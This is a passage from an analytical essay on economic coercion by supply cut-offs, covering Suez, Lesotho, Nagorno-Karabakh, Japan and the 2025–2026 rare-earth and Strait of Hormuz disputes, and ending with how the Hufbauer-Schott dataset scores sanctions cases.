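The British government had fixed the pound at $2.80, so whenever people sold pounds the Bank of England had to buy them with its dollars. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, explains that the Bank tried never to hold less than $2 billion, because it thought traders would take anything lower as a sign of devaluation. Anyone who expected a devaluation had good reason to sell pounds beforehand, and these sales made devaluation more likely. Britain's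 economy was otherwise reasonably healthy, and the country earned more abroad than it spent. Even in December, The Spectator (1956) maintained that the country did not face an economic crisis.

The United States only had to withhold a loan and keep the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from lending, which cost it almost nothing directly. It did not have to start the run on the pound.

On 6 November the British cabinet agreed to a ceasefire. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, had told his colleagues that Britain had lost £100 million, or $280 million, of its reserves in a week. According to the historian Diane Kunz (1990), the true figure was $85 million. She thinks Macmillan knew this and deliberately misled the cabinet, though whether he lied is disputed. His figure was close to the loss for the whole of November, which was $279 million. He was correct that the United States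 would block an IMF loan until Britain accepted a ceasefire.

It is therefore hard to say how much financial pressure mattered on 6 November. The United Nations had voted overwhelmingly for a ceasefire, and the Soviet Union was making threats. Anthony Eden, the prime minister, later wrote that the run on the pound had been the greater danger. If the ministers gave in for financial reasons, they were responding partly to a loss that had not yet happened.

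The United States used oil in a similar way. Egypt had sunk ships to block the canal, and saboteurs had destroyed pumping stations on a pipeline through Syria. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Executive Office Building, Washington, November 4, 1956* records that American officials regarded oil as one of their best bargaining tools and decided to "play hard-to-get". Four days later, President Eisenhower's advisers heard that Europe had about two weeks' supply of crude and would be 10 to 15 per cent short even if every available tanker sailed. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), Eisenhower would consider the emergency supply plan only once there was a ceasefire in Egypt and a United Nations force was at work there. He also feared angering the Arab governments, which might have stopped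 exporting oil. Replacing the lost oil with American oil would have cost Britain dollars, so the oil shortage made its dollar shortage worse.

Macmillan had assumed that a ceasefire would be enough to get a loan. On 22 November, in a telegram published as *Suez and the United States* (1956), he told George Humphrey, the American treasury secretary, that an economic disaster would be a victory for the communists. Humphrey was not persuaded, and said he would help once Britain was obeying the United Nations. Losses in November reduced the reserves to $1.9 billion, according to Time's *Worse to Come*, and Macmillan had to announce this on 4 December.

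The evidence for a financial motive is much better for the withdrawal than for the ceasefire. The British Cabinet's *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet at 10 Downing Street* (1956) records Macmillan's warning on 1 December that the reserves would fall by at least another $300 million that month. He saw no prospect of a fundamental improvement without normal relations with the United States and money from the IMF. At the same meeting, ministers reviewed a draft statement announcing the withdrawal. The government announced it on 3 December. That day Humphrey dropped his objections to a large loan and proposed that Britain draw $561 million from the IMF at once, with another $739 million on call. The total was more than four times the November loss.

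However, Britain conceded less than this sequence suggests. Herbert Hoover Jr, the acting secretary of state, had told Eisenhower's advisers on 8 November that Britain and France had already agreed to leave once the United Nations force moved in. The remaining dispute was mainly over how soon they would go and on what conditions. In the inequality, C had become small while H was growing by the day. q was also high, because the coercer was an ally that did not want the pound to collapse.

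France was less exposed to this pressure because it had drawn all it could from the IMF about three weeks before the November meeting. But it soon withdrew its troops as well. Carrying on without Britain would have been difficult.

### Lesotho, 1986

South Africa surrounds Lesotho and could close every road out. In the 1980s many opponents of apartheid, South Africa's system of white rule, had taken refuge there. Some belonged to the African National Congress (ANC), which South Africa's government regarded as a terrorist organisation. According to Talking Drums' *Lesotho* (1986), South Africa demanded an end to bases for ANC guerrillas. Lesotho's prime minister, Leabua Jonathan, also refused to sign a non-aggression pact, according to South African History Online.

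In mid-December 1985 South Africa demanded that Lesotho act against ANC members who, it claimed, had arrived by air from Mozambique. Africa Portal's briefing *Lesotho's troubled Road* (1986) describes what followed. On 21 December attackers killed six ANC members and three citizens of Lesotho in the capital, Maseru, and the United Nations Security Council condemned South Africa's involvement. On 1 January South Africa began a near-total blockade, which it described as stricter security checks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Coup in Lesotho delights citizens* reported that Lesotho was down to a few days' petrol despite rationing, and that food and medicine were running low.

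Jonathan did not give in. While the border was closed, the South African government talked to his opponents and to the heads of Lesotho's armed forces. One of those heads, Justin Lekhanya, overthrew him that month. Africa Portal dates the coup to 20 January, while South African History Online dates it to 15 January.

The new military council soon announced that it was flying ANC refugees out of the country. About 60 left, and South Africa lifted the blockade. According to one page of South African History Online they went to Zambia, and according to another they went to South Africa. Zambia is much more plausible, because the ANC helped with the airlift, according to a newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand.

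South Africa denied any part in the coup, and Jonathan had many enemies at home. Africa Portal mentions the cancelled elections of September 1985, his party's declining support and the lawlessness of its youth wing. A coup might have happened without the blockade. But the new government acted on South Africa's main demand within days, and the blockade explains that haste better than Jonathan's unpopularity does. The coup did not remove his party from government altogether, since Lekhanya and some of the new ministers were members, as Thabane notes in *Fragment of an Oral History of Opposition to the 1986 Paramilitary Overthrow*.

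Lekhanya overthrew Jonathan in a coup during the blockade of Lesotho. Jonathan would have had to abandon a policy he had defended for years to expel the refugees. Lekhanya had less to lose by expelling them, and he gained power. A cut-off can therefore succeed without changing the targeted leader's mind if someone willing to comply can remove him. Anyone coding the episode for a dataset must decide whether to attribute the coup, as well as the expulsions, to the blockade.

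### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2022–2023

Nagorno-Karabakh lies inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders, but its population was mostly Armenian and had governed itself for about three decades. Azerbaijan won back much of the territory in a 2020 war. The rest then depended on one road to Armenia, the Lachin corridor, where about 2,000 Russian peacekeepers were stationed, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Nagorno-Karabakh*.

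In December 2022 a group of Azerbaijanis blocked the road, saying they were protesting against illegal mining. Azerbaijan's government accused Armenia of using the road to smuggle weapons. Armenia told the International Court of Justice that 120,000 people were running short of food, medicine and fuel. DW's *UN court orders Azerbaijan to end Nagorno-Karabakh roadblock* (2023) reported that the judges voted 13 to 2 in February to order Azerbaijan to end the blockade. The order was binding, but the shortages continued. After 7 July the Red Cross could no longer bring in medical supplies, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum.

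On 9 September 2023 the two sides announced a compromise under which the Lachin road and a road from Azerbaijan would open at the same time. Local officials reported the arrival of Russian Red Cross aid through Azerbaijan three days later (Council on Foreign Relations, 2023). If shortages led the Armenian authorities to accept supplies by that route, the blockade had produced a small concession, but not the larger one of giving up self-government.

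Azerbaijan attacked on 19 September, ten days after the compromise, and the authorities in Nagorno-Karabakh surrendered the next day. They reported 200 dead and 400 wounded, figures repeated in the University Network for Human Rights' *The Last Voices from Artsakh*. Azerbaijan then opened the road to Armenia, and more than 100,600 people left within a week. Armenia called this ethnic cleansing. In November the World Court ordered Azerbaijan to let those who wished to return do so safely, according to the South China Morning Post's *World Court orders Azerbaijan to let ethnic Armenians return to Nagorno-Karabakh* (2023).

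The surrender was a response to the attack rather than compliance with the blockade, so the case is best described as a conquest that the blockade may have made easier. Months without enough fuel and food had probably weakened the defenders, but this is not enough to classify the blockade as denial, because they might have lost almost as quickly with full stores. Azerbaijan had already beaten them in 2020 with far better equipment, they were now much more isolated, and the peacekeepers did not stop the offensive.

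Azerbaijan could take the land without the inhabitants' cooperation. The compromise had also given the Armenians no protection from attack, which gives the next target of such a blockade a reason to doubt that compromising will keep it safe. People who fled told the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner that the sudden opening of the road after nine months of closure made them feel they had to leave at once. They did not take it as a sign that normal life would resume.

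### Japan, 1941 and 1945

Japan first responded to a cut-off by attacking. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and American oil sales soon stopped. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Britain and the Dutch authorities, who controlled the oilfields of what is now Indonesia, took similar steps. The United States wanted Japan to leave Indochina and China, where Japan had been at war for four years. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began its conquest of South-East Asia, including the oilfields.

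The inequality leaves out war to seize the supply, because it compares only conceding with holding out. Suppose H is 100, C is 80 and q is 0.9. The target's expected loss is 80 + (1 − 0.9) × 100 = 90 if it concedes and 100 if it holds out. If it believes that war would bring a loss of only 70, it will fight. Doubling H to 200 raises the loss from conceding to 100 and from holding out to 200, so war still looks like the best option. If H stays at 100 but the demand is halved, so that C is 40, the loss from conceding falls to 50 and the target gives way. Japan also had to decide quickly, because its navy was burning oil that it could not replace. Germany made a similar gamble when it resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917.

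By 1945 American submarines had sunk most of Japan's merchant fleet. The American navy hoped to end the war by blockade and bombardment because its planners thought an invasion would be folly. From March, B-29 bombers also dropped mines into Japanese harbours and straits. According to Wikipedia's *Operation Starvation*, they laid 12,135 mines in 1,529 flights and lost 15 aircraft. The mines sank or damaged 670 ships, and monthly traffic through the port of Kobe fell from 320,000 tons in March to 44,000 in July. According to a RAND report, mines sank or damaged more tonnage in the last six months of the war than all other weapons together. Wikipedia makes the stronger claim that this was true of ships sunk alone.

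Food was short well before then. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's report of 1946, reproduced on a website about the 6th Bomb Group, Japan had imported 19 per cent of its calories before the war, almost the same share as Germany in 1914. The average diet was already only about 2,000 calories a day, so people had less to give up.

Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945. The United States had dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, the day Soviet troops invaded Japanese-held Manchuria. These three events fell within four days, so their timing does not show which was decisive, and historians have argued about it ever since.

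The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion. It credited both the blockade and conventional bombing, and based its conclusion partly on what surviving Japanese leaders said after the defeat. The officer in charge of Japan's minesweeping thought that mines alone might have won the war if the Americans had started laying them earlier.

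Pape's *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993) gave the blockade a central part but explained its effect differently. Pape argued that Japan's leaders gave in because they saw that they could not defend the home islands, not because of hunger or burnt cities. The blockade had deprived their forces and factories of oil and raw materials, and the rapid Soviet victory in Manchuria suggested that the troops at home would fare no better. In his view, Japan would have surrendered at about the same time without any bombing of its cities, atomic or conventional. If he is right, the leaders complied because they had lost the means to resist, so denial and compliance can belong to a single process.

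Ward Wilson gives more weight to the Soviet Union in *The Winning Weapon?* (2007). Japan's leaders hoped to get better terms either by asking the Soviet Union to mediate or by inflicting terrible losses on an American invasion. He argues that both plans were still possible after Hiroshima but not after the Soviet invasion. The Association for Asian Studies' *Learning from Truman's Decision* quotes General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, as advising President Truman beforehand that Soviet entry might be decisive.

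The emperor's surrender broadcast mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb", which supports the atomic explanation. But his message to the armed forces two days later gave the Soviet entry into the war as a reason and did not mention the bomb. He may have given each audience the reason it would most easily accept. Others credit conventional bombing, which killed between 90,000 and 100,000 people in Tokyo on a single night in March. According to the US Army Heritage and Education Center's summary of his history of the B-29, Kenneth Werrell thinks the naval blockade did more to ruin the economy, but that the fire raids had a great emotional effect on the emperor and his civilian advisers.

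Before the atomic bombings, Japan wanted peace but had not accepted its enemies' demand for surrender. It still hoped to bargain through Moscow or to win terms in a last battle. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009) sets out the case of some critics of the bombings, who maintain that Japan was already trying to surrender and that the Americans knew it from decoded messages. But even on 9 August, Japan's inner council of six split evenly over what conditions to insist on, and the emperor had to break the tie. The American reply to his offer left open the possibility of his staying on the throne, which made it easier to concede.

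There is therefore a strong case that the blockade worked as denial, but a weaker one that it caused Japan's surrender in August. No one can know what it would have done alone. The Americans also needed more than three years of war to make it nearly complete.

### The cases compared

The table compares the cases on five points. Japan appears twice because the cut-offs of 1941 and 1945 had such different results.

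| Case | Size of target | Outside help | Control of supply | Main demand | Coercer's use of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez | About 50 million people | None until it agreed to leave | Emergency dollars and some oil | Leave Egypt | None |
| Lesotho | About 1.5 million | Little | Every land border | Expel ANC members | Killings before the closure |
| Nagorno-Karabakh | 120,000 | Peacekeepers and a court order, without effect | The only road to Armenia | Accept Azerbaijani rule | Decisive offensive |
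| Japan, 1941 | Over 70 million | Little | Most imported oil, but not the stockpile | Leave China and Indochina | None before Japan attacked |
| Japan, 1945 | Over 70 million | Hoped for Soviet mediation | Nearly all shipping | Unconditional surrender | Bombing, with invasion planned |

A target's size is a poor predictor of whether it will submit to a cut-off. Britain gave way within weeks, while Nagorno-Karabakh, with a besieged population of only 120,000, kept its own government for nine months. The extent of the coercer's demand is a better predictor. Britain and Lesotho each had to give up a policy, and their states continued much as before. Where the coercer wanted the target's independence or its empire, the cut-off alone did not bring submission, and the submission in 1945 followed a devastating war as well as a cut-off. Germany's surrender of its merchant ships in exchange for food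 in March 1919 was a response to one of the smaller demands, although its army had already lost.

The targets in these cases lacked the outside help available in several of the failures. West Berlin had the airlift, the Netherlands had oil companies willing to reroute tankers, and Germany could buy from neutral neighbours until the Allies stopped the trade. Nobody did as much for Lesotho, and the United States could block the only lender large enough to rescue the pound in time. This may be the most useful of the five differences, because it concerns the target's alternatives as well as the coercer's strength.

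The completeness of a cut-off matters less than it appears to. South Africa also controlled every road into Lesotho in 1983, when an earlier blockade caused what Talking Drums calls severe hardship. But Prime Minister Jonathan stayed in power for almost three more years, and South Africa was still making the same demand in 1986.

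## Rare earths and the Strait of Hormuz, 2025–2026

In early December 2026, two disputes over chokepoints were still open. China was rationing rare earths, a group of 17 metals used mainly in strong magnets, during a trade dispute with the United States. In the Persian Gulf, Iran was attacking ships that used the Strait of Hormuz without its permission, while the American navy blockaded Iranian ports. Because neither dispute had ended, neither can have been chosen for its outcome, which avoids one weakness of the cases of submission. The drawback is that either side could still lose what it had gained.

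### China's share of the supply

Dysprosium and terbium, two "heavy" rare earths, help the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles keep their strength when hot. *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon* (Teer, 2026), a study for the European Union's security research institute, puts China's share at 68 per cent of rare-earth mining, over 90 per cent of refining and 94 per cent of magnet-making. China also refines nearly all the world's heavy rare earths.

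Outside China, rare earth ore is easier to find than refining capacity. In 2025 the United States mined almost 13 per cent of the world's rare earths, and the Australian company Lynas another 7 per cent. But when China introduced its export controls in April of that year, nobody outside the country refined heavy rare earths on a commercial scale.

### The export controls

From 2023, China responded to American tariffs and limits on chip technology by restricting exports of one group of materials after another. The dates in the table come from Teer, except the date of the December 2024 ban, which comes from VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

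| Step by the United States or its allies | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| 2023: limits on chip-making equipment | July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium |
| 17 October 2023: wider limits on chips | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite |
| Late 2024: wider limits on chip technology | December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| 1 February 2025: extra 10 per cent tariff | 4 February 2025: licences for tungsten and four other metals |
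| 2 April 2025: "reciprocal" tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths and many magnets |
| 29 September 2025: export limits extended to affiliates of listed companies | 9 October 2025: much wider rare-earth controls |

China's first four responses had no obvious effect on American policy, since the United States imposed new restrictions after each one. Teer writes that China often introduced controls without reducing supply at once, so they did little immediate harm.

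China's export controls of April 2025 did much more damage. They were not formally a ban, but the Ministry of Commerce, which is supposed to decide on licence applications within 45 days, could leave them pending for months. According to a survey by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, the ministry had approved only 19 of 141 applications by early September. Companies in the survey reported seven production stoppages in August and expected another 46 in September. Over the year, dysprosium and terbium cost four times as much in Europe as in China. Exports of most materials later recovered somewhat but stayed below their earlier levels. Teer thinks the surveys understate the damage, because companies that need another licence avoid complaining.

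China required licences for exports to every country, including those with which it had no tariff dispute. Otherwise American firms could have bought the same materials through third countries, weakening the controls much as rerouted tankers weakened the 1973 oil embargo. Applicants often have to name their customers, and some have had to send photographs of parts such as drone motors. The licences therefore also give China information about other countries' supply chains, an advantage Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

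The October controls would have added five more rare earths, along with battery and refining technology. They would also have covered goods made abroad if Chinese material made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Under these rules, a Japanese magnet made from Australian ore refined in Malaysia could have needed a Chinese licence if any company in its supply chain had used a single Chinese machine.

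The International Energy Agency estimated that the October controls would put production worth $6.5 trillion a year at risk outside China. That figure measures how much production depends on rare earths, not how much would stop. When Germany lost its Russian gas supply, it lost far less than the total output of the factories that had used the gas. But Germany could buy more gas from Norway, while importers of refined dysprosium had no comparable alternative supplier.

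### What each side gave up

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China then suspended the October controls for a year, as well as the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had announced the October controls only three weeks earlier, so it lost little by suspending them. It kept the licensing requirements from April 2025, which had caused the shortages.

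According to Teer, the United States lowered its tariffs, stopped adding limits on technology exports and withdrew some existing ones, partly before the summit and partly at it. The evidence that rare earths caused these changes is stronger for the export limits than for the tariffs. For about eight years, American governments had tried to keep as large a technological lead over China as possible, and in May and June 2025 the Trump administration still seemed ready to impose unprecedented limits. It changed course during a shortage that was stopping car factories, after American carmakers had warned the White House that they might have to move production to China. Trump was in office throughout, so a change of president can't explain the reversal.

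American concessions on tariffs have too many other possible explanations to be credited to rare earths, since China had also imposed tariffs and other countermeasures, and American importers disliked paying more. Even on technology, Teer credits China's success only "partly" to rare earths. He is also arguing for an emergency programme to end Europe's dependence on China, which gives him some reason to stress how well the controls worked. Since China mainly wanted better terms for its trade, Pape would probably call much of the dispute a trade war and not count it as sanctions.

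China also tried to use the shortage against the European Union. Before a summit in July 2025, it suggested it might grant licences faster and pressed the EU to drop its duties on Chinese electric cars. The EU had wanted to discuss subsidised Chinese competition and China's support for Russia, but rare earths became the main topic. This was a much smaller success for China than removing the duties would have been.

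The truce looked fragile by November 2026. On 9 November, China extended the suspension of the October controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, the day the trade truce expires (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). Schelling thought that a compellent threat needs a deadline, and the short extension supplies one. On 24 November, China also extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and the other minerals to 27 January.

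The next day the United States announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners, including one of 20 per cent on China. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* also reports new American export restrictions on artificial intelligence technology, which led South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers to suspend some shipments to China. If that report is correct, the halt to new restrictions lasted little more than a year. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

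The export licensing that China introduced in April 2025 was still in force on 1 December, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's ban on exports to American military users also remained. Teer reports that China has also refused all licences for military use in Europe and elsewhere. For arms manufacturers, the controls therefore work as denial, because nothing a manufacturer offers will get it a licence.

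### Why substitution is slow

Engineers can sometimes use a different magnet, but it usually performs worse. The strongest common type contains neodymium, iron and boron. Samarium-cobalt magnets are weaker but tolerate much more heat, so they are necessary in aircraft engines, where a neodymium magnet could lose its magnetism in flight.

Countries that open new mines still need people who can separate 17 chemically similar elements, turn them into metals and alloys, and make the magnets. China has trained many more people to do this than other countries have. It has banned the export of several of the technologies since 2008, and the suspended controls would stop Chinese citizens from helping foreign refineries without permission. Refining also leaves radioactive waste. Malaysia, where Lynas refines much of its ore, has said it will not allow more permanent dumps.

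Cost may be the largest obstacle. Chinese state companies can afford to sell at a loss, and the world price falls whenever they increase output. The chief executive of Solvay, a Belgian chemicals company, says the firm can refine all 17 rare earths but could not do so profitably for European customers without state support. Governments have begun to provide such support. The American defence department bought 15 per cent of MP Materials, which runs the main American mine, for $400 million, and guaranteed the company a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for two of its products for ten years. Japan has offered Lynas the same minimum price until 2038.

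Even so, the International Energy Agency projects that by 2035, existing and planned capacity outside China will meet only half of non-Chinese demand for mined rare earths, a quarter for refined rare earths and a fifth for magnets.

China has also made it difficult for foreign companies to rely on stockpiles in the meantime, by limiting how much they can store. A company with one of the more generous "general" licences can import no more in a year than its annual average over the previous three years, and no more than a quarter of that amount in any three months. A company that used to import 3,000 kilograms of magnets a year can now buy up to 750 kilograms a quarter, which is just enough to meet its needs if its business has not grown.

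### The effect on future leverage

China has used this chokepoint before, in 2010, when it temporarily reduced exports of rare earths to Japan. The following year a Japanese state agency and a trading company put about $130 million into Lynas, now the largest producer of heavy rare earths outside China that both mines and refines. Molycorp, an American mining company, also tried to fill the gap but went bankrupt in 2015, partly because Chinese overproduction had driven down prices. A monopolist can win back some of its lost leverage by selling cheaply until its new competitors fail, which price guarantees are meant to prevent.

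The 2025 controls had mixed effects on companies. In a European Chamber survey late that year, one in three companies was looking for suppliers outside China, but 11 per cent planned to produce more inside it, since a car or a complete motor can leave China without the licence that a magnet needs. In April 2026 the chamber warned that the controls threatened China's reputation as a reliable supplier (Caixin, *Beijing's Rare Earth Controls Risk Undermining China as a Reliable Supplier*, 2026). Teer thinks China let exports recover in late 2025 to avoid provoking an all-out search for alternatives.

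If the 2035 projection is right, China can use the controls several more times before the alternatives catch up. Each use adds to the reasons for building those alternatives, but any concessions would come years before China lost the customers.

### The closure of Hormuz and the American blockade

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces attacked Iran. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, to shipping it considered hostile. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict-Driven Chokepoint Disruptions* (2026) recounts that within weeks the United States had used every economic tool it had, but none could open another route out for the oil.

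In April, after direct talks in Islamabad failed to produce a lasting settlement, the United States began to blockade Iranian ports, and each country was now trying to coerce the other. The Times of Israel's *'Break the blockade'* describes the US blockade as retaliation for the closure of the strait.

The United States and Iran came closest to a settlement in June, when they signed a memorandum of understanding to end the war. The United States suspended its blockade for about a month, but the understanding collapsed in July. On 13 August, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *US says it can keep naval blockade on Iran 'indefinitely'* that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, saw no limit to how long the navy could keep up the blockade.

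By late September negotiators in New York were discussing a deal in stages for Iran to reopen the strait and the United States to lift its blockade. Diplomats and officials told Reuters that neither side wanted to give up its leverage first, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026). Both sides also needed a deal they could trust to last, since the previous one had not lasted.

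Dividing a deal into stages lets the two sides build trust with little risk. Suppose each blockade is worth 100 as leverage to the side that imposes it. A side that lifts its blockade first and gets nothing in return loses 100. If the two sides exchange concessions in ten equal steps, the first to move never risks more than 10. The American blockade would be easy to lift in stages, because the navy could let out a fixed number of tankers each week. Reopening the strait in stages would be harder, because a shipowner who fears a single mine may not want to send a ship at all.

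### Oil through the strait

The Maritime Executive's *Gulf Oil Exports Rebound to Prewar Levels, Despite Iranian Attacks* reported that Gulf oil exports had recovered almost to their pre-war level by about 1 October. They fell again in November. Daily Sabah's *Hormuz workarounds keep Mideast oil flowing, but risks mount* cites an estimate of 13 million barrels of crude a day for that month, about 80 per cent of the pre-war level.

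Ghaddar and Adomaitis, in *Gulf oil exports edge down in November*, give two higher estimates, 14.4 and 16.1 million barrels, from companies that track tankers. Both include condensate, a very light oil, and the lower one also includes exports from Oman, whose ports lie outside the strait. Tankers were hiding their movements, so all three figures may change. Exports of refined fuels were still about a third below their pre-war level.

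About two-thirds of the crude went through the strait, in a lane that American forces protect near the coast of Oman. Tankers crossed at night with their location systems and their crews' phones switched off. Once outside, they transferred the oil to other tankers for the voyage to Asia. The rest travelled by pipeline to Yanbu, a Saudi port on the Red Sea, and to Fujairah, an Emirati port outside the strait.

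Ship traffic recovered much less than oil exports. Schuler (2026), in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, put it about 65 per cent below the pre-war level in mid-November. The two differ partly because pipelines carry some of the oil and traffic includes ships other than tankers. Traffic counts can also easily miss ships that switch off their location systems. The closure was probably more effective against trade in goods other than crude oil than the oil figures suggest.

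In early December oil cost roughly 30 per cent more than before the war. High prices had reduced demand, and the International Energy Agency expected a surplus in the last quarter of 2026, the first since the war began. But freight to Asia reached $37 a barrel, more than five times the pre-war rate, or $74 million for a very large tanker carrying two million barrels. Gulf states are expected to spend $20–30 billion on new pipelines over the next four or five years, which would permanently weaken Iran's hold on their exports.

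Iran responded by attacking more ships. By one count, there were 37 attacks in October, the most in any month of the war, and by another, at least 33 vessels were damaged in November. The International Maritime Organization has confirmed 26 deaths since February. Iran also threatened to fine or seize ships that used the American lane instead of submitting to Iranian inspection near Larak Island, and it blacklisted 26 tugs. An attack is more likely to destroy a tanker if no tugs are available to tow it or fight the fire.

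On 24 November, Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz closed 'further day by day'* (2026) reported an Iranian claim that three tankers had struck mines while under American escort. A naval information centre could not confirm the claim. Iran has reason to exaggerate such incidents, because shipowners who believe the claims may stay away even if the lane is clear.

The pipelines are also vulnerable. Yemen's Houthi rebels, who are allied with Iran, have attacked Saudi oil installations, and lower flows through a Saudi pipeline contributed to November's fall in exports.

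### The blockade's effect on Iran

Iran had 136 million barrels of oil in storage outside the region when the war began, most of it on tankers off Malaysia and Singapore, so it could keep selling to China after the American navy closed Iranian ports. By early December this reserve was gone. Daily Sabah reports that, because Chinese buyers pay after a delay, Iran's oil income could fall to zero by mid-December.

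Iran's consumer prices in the month to 21 November were 85.8 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the rial fell to a record low of about three million to the dollar. In October, food and drink cost 112.6 per cent more than a year before, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. Bombing and sanctions also damaged the economy, so the blockade accounts for only part of the price rises and the rial's fall.

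The Iranian closure hurt the world economy less as the Gulf states and shipowners found ways round it, while the American blockade hurt Iran more as the stored oil ran out. This gave the American government a reason to wait. Iran had a different reason to wait, because the Democrats had won the midterm elections in November, partly because the war was unpopular, and would take control of Congress in January. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, expects Iran to see whether the Democrats stop funding the war before it tries to break the blockade by force.

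### Demands and results by early December

Iran offered to reopen the strait within 48 hours if the United States met seven conditions, which Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) lists:

- lift the blockade;
- withdraw American forces from the areas around Iran;
- stop making threats;
- end the war against Iran and its allies;
- pay for war damage;
- lift sanctions;
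- release Iran's frozen assets.

The National's *Iran says Strait of Hormuz will not reopen* (2026) reported on 4 October that Iran had set seven conditions. On 4 December, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, ruled out any exceptions. Iran wanted to discuss its nuclear programme only afterwards.

The United States wanted free passage through the strait. It had also sought inspections of the nuclear sites damaged since June 2025 and the removal of Iran's highly enriched uranium. On 1 December Trump said he no longer needed or wanted an agreement, but Qatar, one of the mediators, said contacts were continuing.

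Neither side had obtained much through its blockade. Iran had gained a month's relief over the summer but had achieved none of its main aims. The United States had got most of the oil moving again, but by escorting tankers without Iran's agreement. Iran had conceded nothing on uranium. In September a senior Iranian official was willing to consider a deal in stages, which Reuters' sources linked to the economic cost of the conflict. This is some evidence that the US blockade was having an effect, although Iran was still far from complying.

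In terms of the inequality, Iran's demands made C too high for the United States, which would have had to withdraw its forces from the region and pay compensation, while the closure of the strait was becoming easier to bear. American pressure failed partly because q was too low. After the collapse in July, Iran had little reason to trust another promise, and Trump's statement that he wanted no agreement gave it even less. The blockade might still work as denial, by weakening Iran enough to make it harmless.

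Iran might also decide to fight before it grows weaker, as Japan did in 1941. On 1 December Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, threatened to stop all oil exports from the Gulf, including those by pipeline, if the blockade continued. Hamidreza Azizi of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, thinks Iran may prefer to risk escalation now rather than wait until its position is worse.

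### The two disputes compared

China gained more from its rare earth controls than Iran gained from trying to close the Strait of Hormuz, partly because China's chokepoint was harder to bypass. Naval escorts could bring out oil already in Gulf ports, but buyers cut off from China needed dysprosium that nobody elsewhere had refined. Iran also depended on the strait for its own oil exports, so the United States could block them in return. The United States could retaliate against China only by restricting other goods, such as chips.

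China could also apply pressure more easily, by leaving export applications unanswered, while Iran had to attack ships and risk a larger war. China could choose whom to target, approving a car company's application and refusing an arms manufacturer's. Iran tried to be selective too, by inspecting ships, but the higher oil price affected everyone.

China's demands were also much smaller. A government can lower a tariff by a few points and raise it again if the other side cheats. Iran wanted the United States to end a war, pay for it and leave the region. Two cases are too few to tell whether the size of the demand or the strength of the chokepoint mattered more.

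Japan offers a partial test, because China used the same monopoly against it in a political dispute. In late 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that Japan's armed forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In early 2026 China stopped all exports of certain critical materials to Japan. In late November, BOL News still considered it unclear whether China would relax its restrictions on rare earths for Japan, as it had for the United States. After most of a year, Japan had apparently not done enough to get the restrictions lifted. But China may have wanted mainly to discourage other governments from making similar statements about Taiwan, and it is very hard to know how many such statements it prevented.

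## How often sanctions succeed

In 1982, two former US Treasury officials, Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, started collecting sanctions cases with the help of Kimberly Ann Elliott. Their dataset set the pattern for recording sanctions as successes or failures, which scholars will eventually have to do for the disputes over rare earths and Hormuz. The three reported that about a third of sanctions worked, whereas most people in 1982 believed that they never did.

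The figure soon mattered in politics. In December 1990 Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait within one or two years. Scholarly admirers and critics of sanctions both cited the study in support of their views, according to the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000). In 1997 Pape examined each case the study counted as a success and accepted only five.

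### Choosing the cases

The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) counts anything that fits its definition of a sanction, given earlier, including a threat alone. In that definition, a government's usual dealings with the target are those that would probably have taken place without the sanction, including aid.

The list leaves out ordinary bargaining over trade, finance and taxes, and most bans on selling weapons. It includes disputes over property seized from foreign companies, because these often had a political side during the Cold War. It also includes wartime blockades, and starts with the blockade of Germany in 1914. Later entries include the Berlin blockade, Suez, the Arab oil embargo and Lesotho.

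Hufbauer and colleagues admit that they probably missed many sanctions between smaller powers, which are poorly documented in English. They may also have missed sanctions that major powers imposed quietly and threats made in private. The United States, alone or with allies, was the coercer in 109 of their 174 cases, and that large share may be partly due to the sources they could read.

### Scoring a case

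Each case gets two scores from 1 to 4. The wording here follows the 2007 edition.

| Score | How far the coercer achieved its aim | What the sanctions contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not at all | They made things worse |
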